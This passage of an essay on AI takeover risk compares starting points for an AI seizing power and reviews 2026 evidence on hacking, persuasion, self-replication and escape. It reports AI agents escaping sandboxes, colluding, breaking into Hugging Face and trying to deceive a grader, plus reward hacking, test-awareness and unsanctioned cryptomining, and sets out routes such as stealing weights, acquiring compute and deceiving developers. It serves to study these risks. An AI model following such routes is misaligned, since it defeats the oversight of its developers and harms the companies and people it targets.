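An AI system would find plenty of political divisions to exploit, both between countries and among the parties and companies within them, and some of these groups would welcome a powerful helper. It might also gain influence by making convincing claims about what would come later. The conquerors gained respect by claiming to represent a distant empire that would soon send reinforcements, which in Cortés's case was a lie. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI system could similarly claim that every future system would give the same advice, so people might as well accept it now.

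An AI system would have some advantages over human conquerors, none of whom has ruled the whole world. One explanation offered in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk was that communication gets harder over longer distances and across language barriers. A participant later estimated that large premodern empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, soon broke apart in a war of succession. An AI system could copy itself, and its copies could exchange information almost instantly. Distance and language would therefore not hinder it much, though rivalry among its copies might.

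An AI system would lack several advantages that the Spaniards had. People built the system, so they are not technologically isolated from it, and its opponents would have computers, weapons and often AI of their own. It would have no earlier conquests to learn from. Kokotajlo thought that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, but none of his three cases can test that. Disease would weaken its opponents only if an epidemic happened to break out or the system caused one, and the disruption would also harm a system that relied on human workers.

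The Spaniards could also fight hand to hand, and they did not need anyone's permission in Mexico to survive. An AI system runs on machines that other people own, and its allies might be able to switch it off. The governor's attempt to arrest Cortés resembles a developer's attempt to shut down a disobedient system. Cortés won because he had his own troops, but a system without troops would have to hide, bargain or already be running somewhere its developer could not reach.

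### Starting points compared

The arguments about numbers, positions and allies support a rough ordering of starting points. The table gives the ability an AI system seems to need from each one to take over the world, not just one company or country. Nobody has measured these requirements, so the entries are judgements.

| Starting point | What the system already has | Ability it still seems to need |
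|---|---|---|
| An internet connection | A way to communicate and use online services | Exceptional skill at hacking, persuasion or earning money, and at staying hidden while it grows |
| A connection and a wealthy helper | Money, a legal identity and someone to act in the physical world | Enough persuasion to keep the helper loyal, and some skill that can outgrow its rivals' |
| A trusted adviser's role in a large company | Influence over staff, money and products | Better judgement than the executives, and advice whose real purpose they cannot detect |
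| Hundreds of millions of copies on companies' servers | Labour and computing power | Expert human skill in most fields, shared aims, and the ability to deceive the companies |
| An alliance with one side in a war | Soldiers, territory and a common enemy | Better strategy than the other side and its AI, and a way to stay in charge after the victory |
| A position inside a leading AI laboratory | Powerful computers, research tools and influence over later systems | AI research skill well beyond that of rival laboratories, and the ability to pass safety tests while hiding its aims |
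| A position inside a major government or its armed forces | Official authority or direct control of weapons | Military and political competence, long deception of its superiors, and a way to overcome other nuclear powers |

A better starting point changes which abilities a system needs, as well as how strong they must be. A system with only an internet connection mainly has to acquire resources. Inside a laboratory or an army, it already has much of what it needs, but it works among people whose job is to check on it, so deception becomes more important.

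A system with access to a laboratory's computers could also use them to improve itself, raising its ability and its resources together, perhaps before anyone outside knew of the danger. Seizing a government would give the system control of an army, but that would not make it more intelligent, and other states would see the coup and prepare for its next move.

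## How close do the AI systems of 2026 come on each ability?

Bostrom's standards for a superpower are relative, so a test score means little without knowing the system's opponents and resources. Most recent tests cover OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The newest public versions, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both came out in November 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the abilities of such systems "jagged" because a system may excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. A high score on one of the six abilities is therefore weak evidence about the other five.

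### Intelligence amplification

To improve itself without help, a system would have to do AI research from the first idea to the finished result. Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked two models to invent a training method that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and neither had internet access. Each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, equal to running one chip for about four months.

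Newer models came out during the project. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so Owen and Bye used them to test whether a model could carry out the method after being trained on a description of it.

| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, 15% after allowing for slower training |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | No real improvement |
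| Claude Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Less than SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably remembered it from training | The highest score, from a partial copy of SDPO, but still less than SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably remembered it from training | Tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments |

Even the models that knew the method could not reproduce its full benefit. The write-ups were also misleading. Both original models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning records show they recognized this would inflate their results. Owen and Bye could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The difference matters for a takeover because a system that mistakes luck for progress would build each new version of itself on changes that do nothing. A system that only misleads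 its graders might do better work when it cares about the result.

The test covers a single invention and a modest amount of computing power, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a 2026 report on two case studies, describes a similar failure. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The report argues that most other tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, while real research is often neither narrow nor easy to check.

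Figures from OpenAI itself suggest much faster progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this ability the source of most of a model's intelligence. The usual measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

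log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of words or word fragments in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the word or fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to this power. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

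This could be the start of an intelligence explosion, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept making discoveries. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, then use computing power already available for a larger model. On this account, the sudden drop came from working through a backlog, and progress should slow when the backlog runs out. gw does not claim to have proved this, but thinks it should be the default explanation. Ten months of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

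Loss is also an incomplete measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because the test text is short. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the corresponding curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He also stressed that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

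Both sets of results can be true, because Epoch AI tested what models can do alone, while OpenAI's curve reflects the combined work of its researchers, models and computers. METR's *Notes* include an estimate of how much AI adds to such a team, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

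A doubling does not clearly put Anthropic at Bostrom's crossover, because credit can't be divided neatly between contributions that multiply each other. Half of the output would disappear without the AI, but most of it would also disappear without the people if models working alone do as badly as they did in Epoch AI's test.

Even with all the credit, the system would be far below the standard for a superpower. Suppose that a laboratory does a share f of the world's human AI research and that AI multiplies its output by m. The increase is (m − 1) × f, and everyone's unaided research adds up to 1. The system contributes more than all these people only if

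(m − 1) × f > 1, which means m > 1 + 1 ÷ f

If a laboratory did a fifth of the world's research, its AI would have to multiply the laboratory's output more than six times to contribute more than everyone else combined, including the laboratory's own researchers. If the AI doubled the output, it would contribute one-fifth as much as everyone else. The laboratory's share is an invented figure, but doubling would not be enough at any plausible share.

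Google's Gemini 4 Argon model also falls short of a much lower standard, by Google's own assessment. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that, according to Google's documentation, the model reached neither of Google's warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and one for accelerating it. FutureSearch estimated about a 30 percent chance that Google would report crossing such a level by the end of 2027. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow, so a crossing might not be obvious when it happens.

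### Strategizing

No test measures strategic skill as a whole. Forecasting is the part with the best data, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting programs on questions that the forecasting site Metaculus posted between May and August. The professionals, as a team, led the programs by 0.26 points a question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

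Matching the best human forecasters does not meet Bostrom's standard, since a government or company can hire those people. An AI forecaster could still give its owner an advantage if it were fast and cheap enough to consult on thousands of decisions that nobody would take to a team of professionals. The result also came from a group of ten programs, and a single system might do worse.

Forecasters answer questions that someone else has chosen, and their forecasts usually don't affect the outcome. A strategist has to decide which questions matter, and faces opponents who adapt to what the strategist does. The tournament's questions also covered only a few months, while the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario might require a plan that stays coherent for years.

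Some evidence suggests that current models are weaker at setting priorities than at prediction. When Epoch AI gave recent models research tasks from its own work, they tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. These ordinary failures of judgement would add up over a long plan. A system that commits to its first idea could spend months on a poor route to power before looking for a better one.

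Recent models have become better at recognizing when people are testing them, a skill that a secret plan would need. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a temptation looked like a trap. A system that can do this could behave well whenever someone is checking.

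That is still a long way from a successful deception, which would also require the system to act consistently across millions of conversations and to know what its developers can see. But it weakens the other evidence about strategy, because a low score might mean either that a system lacks an ability or that it did not show it. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release, since models can tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

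### Social manipulation

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI predate the current models. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models. People rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the model argued for one side.

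The average conversation moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive setup moved them by about 16. Training a model specifically for persuasion raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The most effective approach was to present a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

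When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. At that rate, a shift of 9 points would shrink to 3 or 4. That is lasting by the standards of political campaigns, and it could decide a close election if a system reached enough voters. But it is far weaker than the propaganda Bostrom imagined, which would persuade whole nations to disarm.

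The researchers provided people who had agreed to talk to the AI system and paid them for their time. Outside the experiment, a system would have to find willing people itself. The experiment also measured only opinions, which people can change without risking anything. A system seeking power would need people to act, and perhaps to break rules or risk their jobs, for example by smuggling a hard drive out of a laboratory. Becoming 9 points more favourable to a tax policy does not show that someone would do this.

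Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments. A system that only matches human persuaders has no superpower, but it can hold very many conversations at once. In the mail-order scenario, the system needs only one compliant helper. If one stranger in 100,000 would follow odd instructions for money, a system that wrote to a million might expect to find ten. Many of the others might report it, so the approach works best when the request looks harmless.

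Newer models may be considerably more persuasive than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Their results suggest that a developer could train a persuasive model without waiting for a larger one. It is unclear how much more persuasive models could become, because there is less room to improve an argument that already presents the best evidence.

### Hacking

The most recent gains are easiest to see in hacking. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure.

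The designers of earlier simulations left a weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy had none. The institute built it with the security company SpecterOps and followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
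|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive had expected the network to hold out much longer.

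Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability under the same conditions. If the true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be p¹², which is below 5 percent when p is less than about 78 percent. A much lower rate would therefore be hard to reconcile with the result.

However, the conditions made the task easier for the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Safeguards affect what the public can do with a model, but they are less relevant to a system that acts against its developers, since it might get round them or run somewhere they do not apply. The head start matters more, because it makes it hard to say how the model would have done from outside the network.

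Because Zero Energy has no defenders, it provides evidence about how fast a system could grow but almost none about the risk that someone would stop it. In the earlier model of growth and detection, whether a takeover could work depends on both. An active security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack, and an AI system might work more slowly if it detected monitoring.

Bostrom's standard requires comparing a system with security experts. Two models repeatedly broke into an expert-designed network without help, which is a reasonable approximation to that comparison. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models have reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. Of the six abilities, hacking is where a system comes closest to having a superpower over unaided people.

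The low price also reduces the money a system would need at the start. Almost anyone who can pay for a model can afford a $168 attempt, and a successful theft could pay for many more attempts. But the price covers only the use of the model. OpenAI had already paid for the computers and the training, and an escaped system would have to find its own hardware capable of running a model that large.

### Technology research

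Technology research combines design, which a system can do on a computer, with physical work, which it can't. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how well a model can do the design part. It describes how Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher found a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature method meant to resist attack by quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

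The discovery effectively halves HAWK's key strength, which is measured as an exponent. If breaking a scheme would have taken 2¹²⁸ steps, halving its strength reduces the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The model took 60 hours to make the discovery, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, and the discovery harmed no one because nobody was using it.

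Here the model found something specialists had missed. But the problem suited the model because it was purely mathematical and a correct answer could be checked. Anthropic also supplied the researcher and a budget that few outsiders could afford. Breaking one signature scheme is impressive, but it is a single result in one field, far below Bostrom's combined standard.

Laboratory work has been harder to improve. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and access to AI models made no significant difference.

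The models in the trial date from mid-2025, so the result does not show the limits of current ones. A sample of 153 could also be too small to detect a modest benefit. The trial is still a useful check on written tests of the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to make biological weapons. The trial suggests that a novice with a good adviser still lacks much of the practical skill needed to carry out the advice in a laboratory.

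Trials with present models cannot test whether a superintelligence could make the mail-order scenario work with an unskilled helper. But the helper's skill and equipment would limit what a system like those of 2026 could make. A research system with access to an automated laboratory would have a far better start than one with only an email account.

### Economic productivity

Employers pay for finished work, so the most informative tests of economic productivity use real tasks and real workplace standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly perform, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. When a senior researcher at Epoch AI had earlier tried to hand over his own job to AI, it failed every task. By October 2026, the best models,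 Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two-thirds of the requirements on average.

Epoch AI (2026) repeated the exercise in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. None of the six models tested met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre.

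Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but it might earn less than 82 percent of a salary, because a customer may reject a report with one serious mistake, and someone has to find the mistake first. Similarly, according to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that recent agents wrote and that passed an automated test. The models in Epoch AI's test also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they would have been poor judges of what still needed fixing.

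Running a business also requires skills such as setting prices and refusing bad offers. In Project Vend, Anthropic (2025) let Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in its office for about a month. The model looked for suppliers, chose the stock and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into giving discounts. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year. Sonnet 3.7 is now several generations old, so the loss is weak evidence of what a current model would earn, but the discounts show why a system that trades with strangers has to resist manipulation as well as practise it.

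Bostrom's standard for economic productivity is the hardest of the six to approach, and the models of 2026 do not yet reliably replace one employee at Epoch AI, a small research organization. But to rent a computer, a system starting with very little would need only some customers who will pay for imperfect work, and many jobs have lower standards than Epoch AI's.

### Superpowers when rivals have similar models

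Current systems are strongest at hacking and mathematical research. In each, a model has done something that experts had failed to do or had tried to prevent. Current systems also forecast as well as the best people. In persuasion, paid work and AI research, they do some parts very well but still depend on people for the rest. There is the least evidence about their abilities in laboratory work and long-term strategy.

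No known system has a superpower in Bostrom's full sense. Current systems fall far short in intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity. In hacking, the obstacle is instead that a system might outclass human experts and still face defenders who use an equally capable model. Such a system would have a superpower in Bostrom's extended sense, but the evidence from Zero Energy doesn't establish even that, because nobody was defending the network.

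Rivals also raise the standard for research. In the earlier example, AI multiplied the output of one laboratory by m, while everyone else worked without it. If the other laboratories' AI multiplies their output by k, the first laboratory's system contributes more than everyone else combined only if

(m − 1) × f > f + k × (1 − f)

The right-hand side adds the work of the laboratory's own staff to that of its rivals and their AI. With f at one-fifth, the condition becomes m > 2 + 4k. If AI doubles the rivals' output, the leader's AI has to multiply the leader's output by more than ten. If all the laboratories have equally good AI, so that k equals m, the condition can be met only if the leader already does more than half of the world's research.

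Similar models can help defenders in other ways. A company found the weakness in HAWK and published it before anyone relied on the scheme. Software already in use takes longer to repair, and its owners may never install the repair, so an attacker with the same model could still have the advantage for a while.

A short lead could matter more than these comparisons suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra did so in every run it finished. If one step between models can make that much difference, a laboratory a few months ahead might briefly have an ability that nobody else can match. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures include an internal model with a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the systems in public tests may no longer be the most capable.

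## How far could a system get from internet access alone?

An AI system with only internet access also has the computers it runs on, which someone is paying for. If they belong to its developer, the system needs no money of its own, but the developer can switch it off. To run anywhere else, it needs other suitable computers, a way to pay for them or take them over, and a copy of its own weights, the huge set of numbers that stores what it learned in training.

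OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret, so one of those models would have to steal its own weights before it could move to other computers. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A closed system could perhaps set up an open model as a substitute, or train a smaller model to imitate itself. Either substitute would be a different system, probably less capable and perhaps with other aims.

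Renting hardware for a modest open model is cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, an AI processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. That comes to about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needs two newer processors, which together rent for about $44,000 to $70,000 a year. The most capable models may need specialized equipment and far more of it, which would make the systems with the best chance of gaining power the hardest to move to new hardware.

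### The case that a connection is enough

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, Toby Ord described how a system might begin by hiding thousands of backup copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, then take over millions more machines. It could steal from their owners' bank accounts, and bribe, blackmail or persuade people to help it. Ord pointed out that hackers and criminals of ordinary human intelligence had already done all of this using only the internet.

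Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) relies on one example, Satoshi Nakamoto, whose real identity is unknown. Nakamoto posted the design for Bitcoin on the internet, kept a large stock of the currency and became a multibillionaire when other people adopted it. Alexander concluded that a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do at least as well.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI system called Sable escaping from the company that trained it. Sable acquires money, computers and human helpers, and secretly causes an epidemic. People then give it more computers and robots because they need its help against the disease, and eventually Sable no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an example of a route and do not expect events to follow it. They argue that a superintelligence would find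 a better one.

Ord points out that criminals have taken each of his early steps, so each is possible. But different criminals took them at different times, and many were caught. A single system would have to complete all the steps, in an order that works, while companies and police tried to stop it.

### Staying in operation

A hidden backup doesn't run until something loads it onto a suitable computer, so the thousands of copies Ord describes could preserve a system for years without keeping it running. In 2024 METR described a more demanding case, "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

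The AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests the skills a system would need to replicate over the internet. Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute reports results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by the summer of 2025. The leading models did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. The tests were simplified and run separately, so a model that did well on them could still fail to complete the whole sequence. The institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

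A few months later, Air and colleagues tested the steps together by telling AI agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
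|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Claude's success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and later models are much better at hacking than any in the table. In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next machine. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after a single initial instruction.

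These targets were far easier than most real ones. Each had one simple security flaw, no active defences and a suitable processor, and stored the login details the agent needed. The agents also knew where to find each target, and they did not have to steal Qwen's weights, which are public.

A little arithmetic shows which of these conditions matters most. If a copy succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts and makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, it leaves n × p new copies on average. The population grows only if

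n × p > 1

In the third round of another chain experiment, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6 percent of the runs in which it did not refuse. At that rate, each copy would need about 17 attempts to make one new copy. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might take less than a day if failures took no longer. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If enough targets were this easy, the copies would multiply faster than people could find them.

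Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding servers that have suitable processors, are reachable, and are easy to break into. They did not test whether their agents could find such servers.

### The July 2026 incident

Two months after that experiment, OpenAI's models broke into a real company. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, never planned for release, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The models worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from other systems and had no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

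The agents reached the open internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI found that they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into accounts at other services. OpenAI (2026) linked four to the attack, including one the agents used to relay their traffic and one they used to store data.

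Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of the research model.

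Many of the agents had accidentally been given exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They already knew how to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automatic marker would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

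All the large projects that Wijk and colleagues describe served this narrow purpose. The agents tried to deceive the marker, alter their records, replace the programs they were supposed to attack and get better internet access. None of these projects involved earning money, hiring people or moving the model's weights to outside computers. That does not prove that no agent tried, but it distinguishes the incident from an attempt to escape permanently. The agents reached other companies' machines, but the models still depended on computers that OpenAI provided.

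In October 2026 the researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguished AI systems breaking in or out, which has happened, from full escape, which he called hypothetical. A full escape would require a system to keep running where its developer could not stop it. The July agents broke both in and out. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had also left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

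People drew very different lessons from the attack. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, called it the clearest warning yet that AI is approaching catastrophically dangerous levels of intelligence and agency. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blamed companies that give a model hacking tools and let it run for days without watching it. OpenAI had some monitoring, but Newport is right about how much the company supplied. The agents started without an internet connection, but they had advanced models, expensive computers, thousands of potential collaborators and several days to work.

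The incident is therefore strong evidence of what a well-equipped system can do to an unprepared company, but much weaker evidence of what a system could do if it started with only an internet connection and had to acquire its other resources.

### Obtaining money

A system could steal money or earn it from customers who accept imperfect work. To rent one A100 GPU, it would need to make only $1 or $2 an hour after other expenses. RepliBench found models relatively strong at the early financial steps.

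Some evidence already exists of an AI agent trying to earn money without being told to. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) reports second-hand that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba noticed suspicious traffic from its training servers. The traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team traced it to an agent in training and reported that nobody had instructed the agent to mine. The agent was using its developer's computing power, so the case shows a system diverting resources it already had, and security alerts exposed the activity.

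Alexander's example of Nakamoto sets a higher target. It shows that an anonymous person can become very rich online, but not that a sufficiently clever one can expect to. Nakamoto had an idea that millions of people eventually wanted to use, and the currency took years to become valuable. Many people have since launched currencies that earned them nothing.

Growing large costs far more than surviving. Renting 10,000 A100s for a year at the same prices would cost about $88 million to $175 million, and a customer spending that much would attract attention. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services in six days just to analyse the July agents' activity, using credits from OpenAI. A system without a sponsor would have to pay for work on this scale itself or steal the means to do it.

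Money is probably not the main obstacle to an AI system's survival. To compete with governments or leading AI companies, however, a system would need many orders of magnitude more money, and would have to spend it without revealing that it is an AI.

### Obtaining computing power

Ord imagined a system taking over millions of insecure computers. Alexander suggested a virus that would put part of the system on every computer in the world, so that the parts could work together as complete copies. Criminals already control large networks of infected computers, which they use to send spam or overwhelm websites.

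An advanced AI model is hard to run on a network of infected computers. An infected office computer can send an email on its own, but it usually lacks the memory and processing power to run a large model. Splitting the model among many such machines would force them to exchange data constantly over slow connections. A million infected computers could hide backup copies, pass on messages or provide stolen passwords without giving the system much more capacity to think.

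The system would also have to send its weights to their destination. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes. Sending them would take about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The transfer and the sudden use of expensive processors might reveal the system. However, legitimate AI companies also move large models and run processors at full power, so defenders could easily confuse the system's activity with theirs.

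Smaller models ease some of these problems. Air and colleagues note that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough to run on a powerful consumer graphics card, and it was as successful in their test as GPT-5.4. If small models keep improving, many more computers will be able to run a model that can replicate itself. But the most capable models may remain too large for those machines. An escaped system would also need more than skill at breaking into easy targets to outmatch the companies and governments looking for it.

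A system with internet access could rent computers or hack into them. To rent them, it would have to pass identity checks or find someone to rent them on its behalf, and the provider could close its account. It wouldn't have to pay for hacked computers, but their owners could disconnect them. Either way, it would need to keep replacing lost machines, and computers powerful enough to run advanced AI are much easier to count and guard than ordinary ones.

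### Recruiting people

A human helper could rent computers, open a bank account or sign a lease for an AI system. Alexander treated Hitler's rise as a lower limit on what a persuasive superintelligence could achieve.

The comparison with Hitler leaves out most of his advantages. He appeared in person, led a political party and exploited a national crisis. Powerful people also helped him into office because they thought he would be useful. An anonymous system could more easily pay people to run ordinary errands than inspire the loyalty he did. Errands might be enough at first, because someone can rent a server for a stranger without knowing that the stranger is an AI system.

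In the July incident, the agents were very good at recruiting one another. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part. Some agents persuaded others that were running out of computing budget to risk failing their own exercises to help the group. But nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar goals, so their success is weak evidence of how people would respond to recruitment by an AI.

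There is less evidence of agents trying to influence people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most serious examples, an agent proposed a harmful change to a program under a misleading description. Agents also asked for access to private data on Hugging Face. A few requests succeeded, while others received no answer.

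Fortune (2026) reports that in other tests, the AI Security Institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and erased the evidence. Some agents had directed harmful activity at real people and organizations for a sustained period. A system that can maintain a false identity has one of the skills it needs to find helpers, but it may not be able to keep them once they become suspicious.

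*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists recruiting human help among the signs that a system is acquiring resources without permission. Recruitment is useful to watch for because helpers leave evidence. They have bank accounts and phones, they talk to friends, and police can offer them leniency in exchange for information.

An AI system seems able to easily find one or two people to do harmless-looking tasks. Building a secret organization whose members knowingly help it against other humans would be much harder, and no known case comes close.

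### Acting in the physical world

To rule the world, an AI system would need to control physical things that a computer cannot move by itself. It would need electricity, replacement chips, weapons or another means of force, and people or machines to maintain them.

Alexander suggested that if a virus gave an AI system control of every computer, including those that aim nuclear weapons, the system could threaten people until they gave it enough resources to build its own industry. But infecting every online computer would not be enough, because nuclear-armed states keep their launch systems apart from the public internet and rely on crews to carry out orders. Even if the threat worked, the people building the factories would know they were building them for the system, and could delay or sabotage the work.

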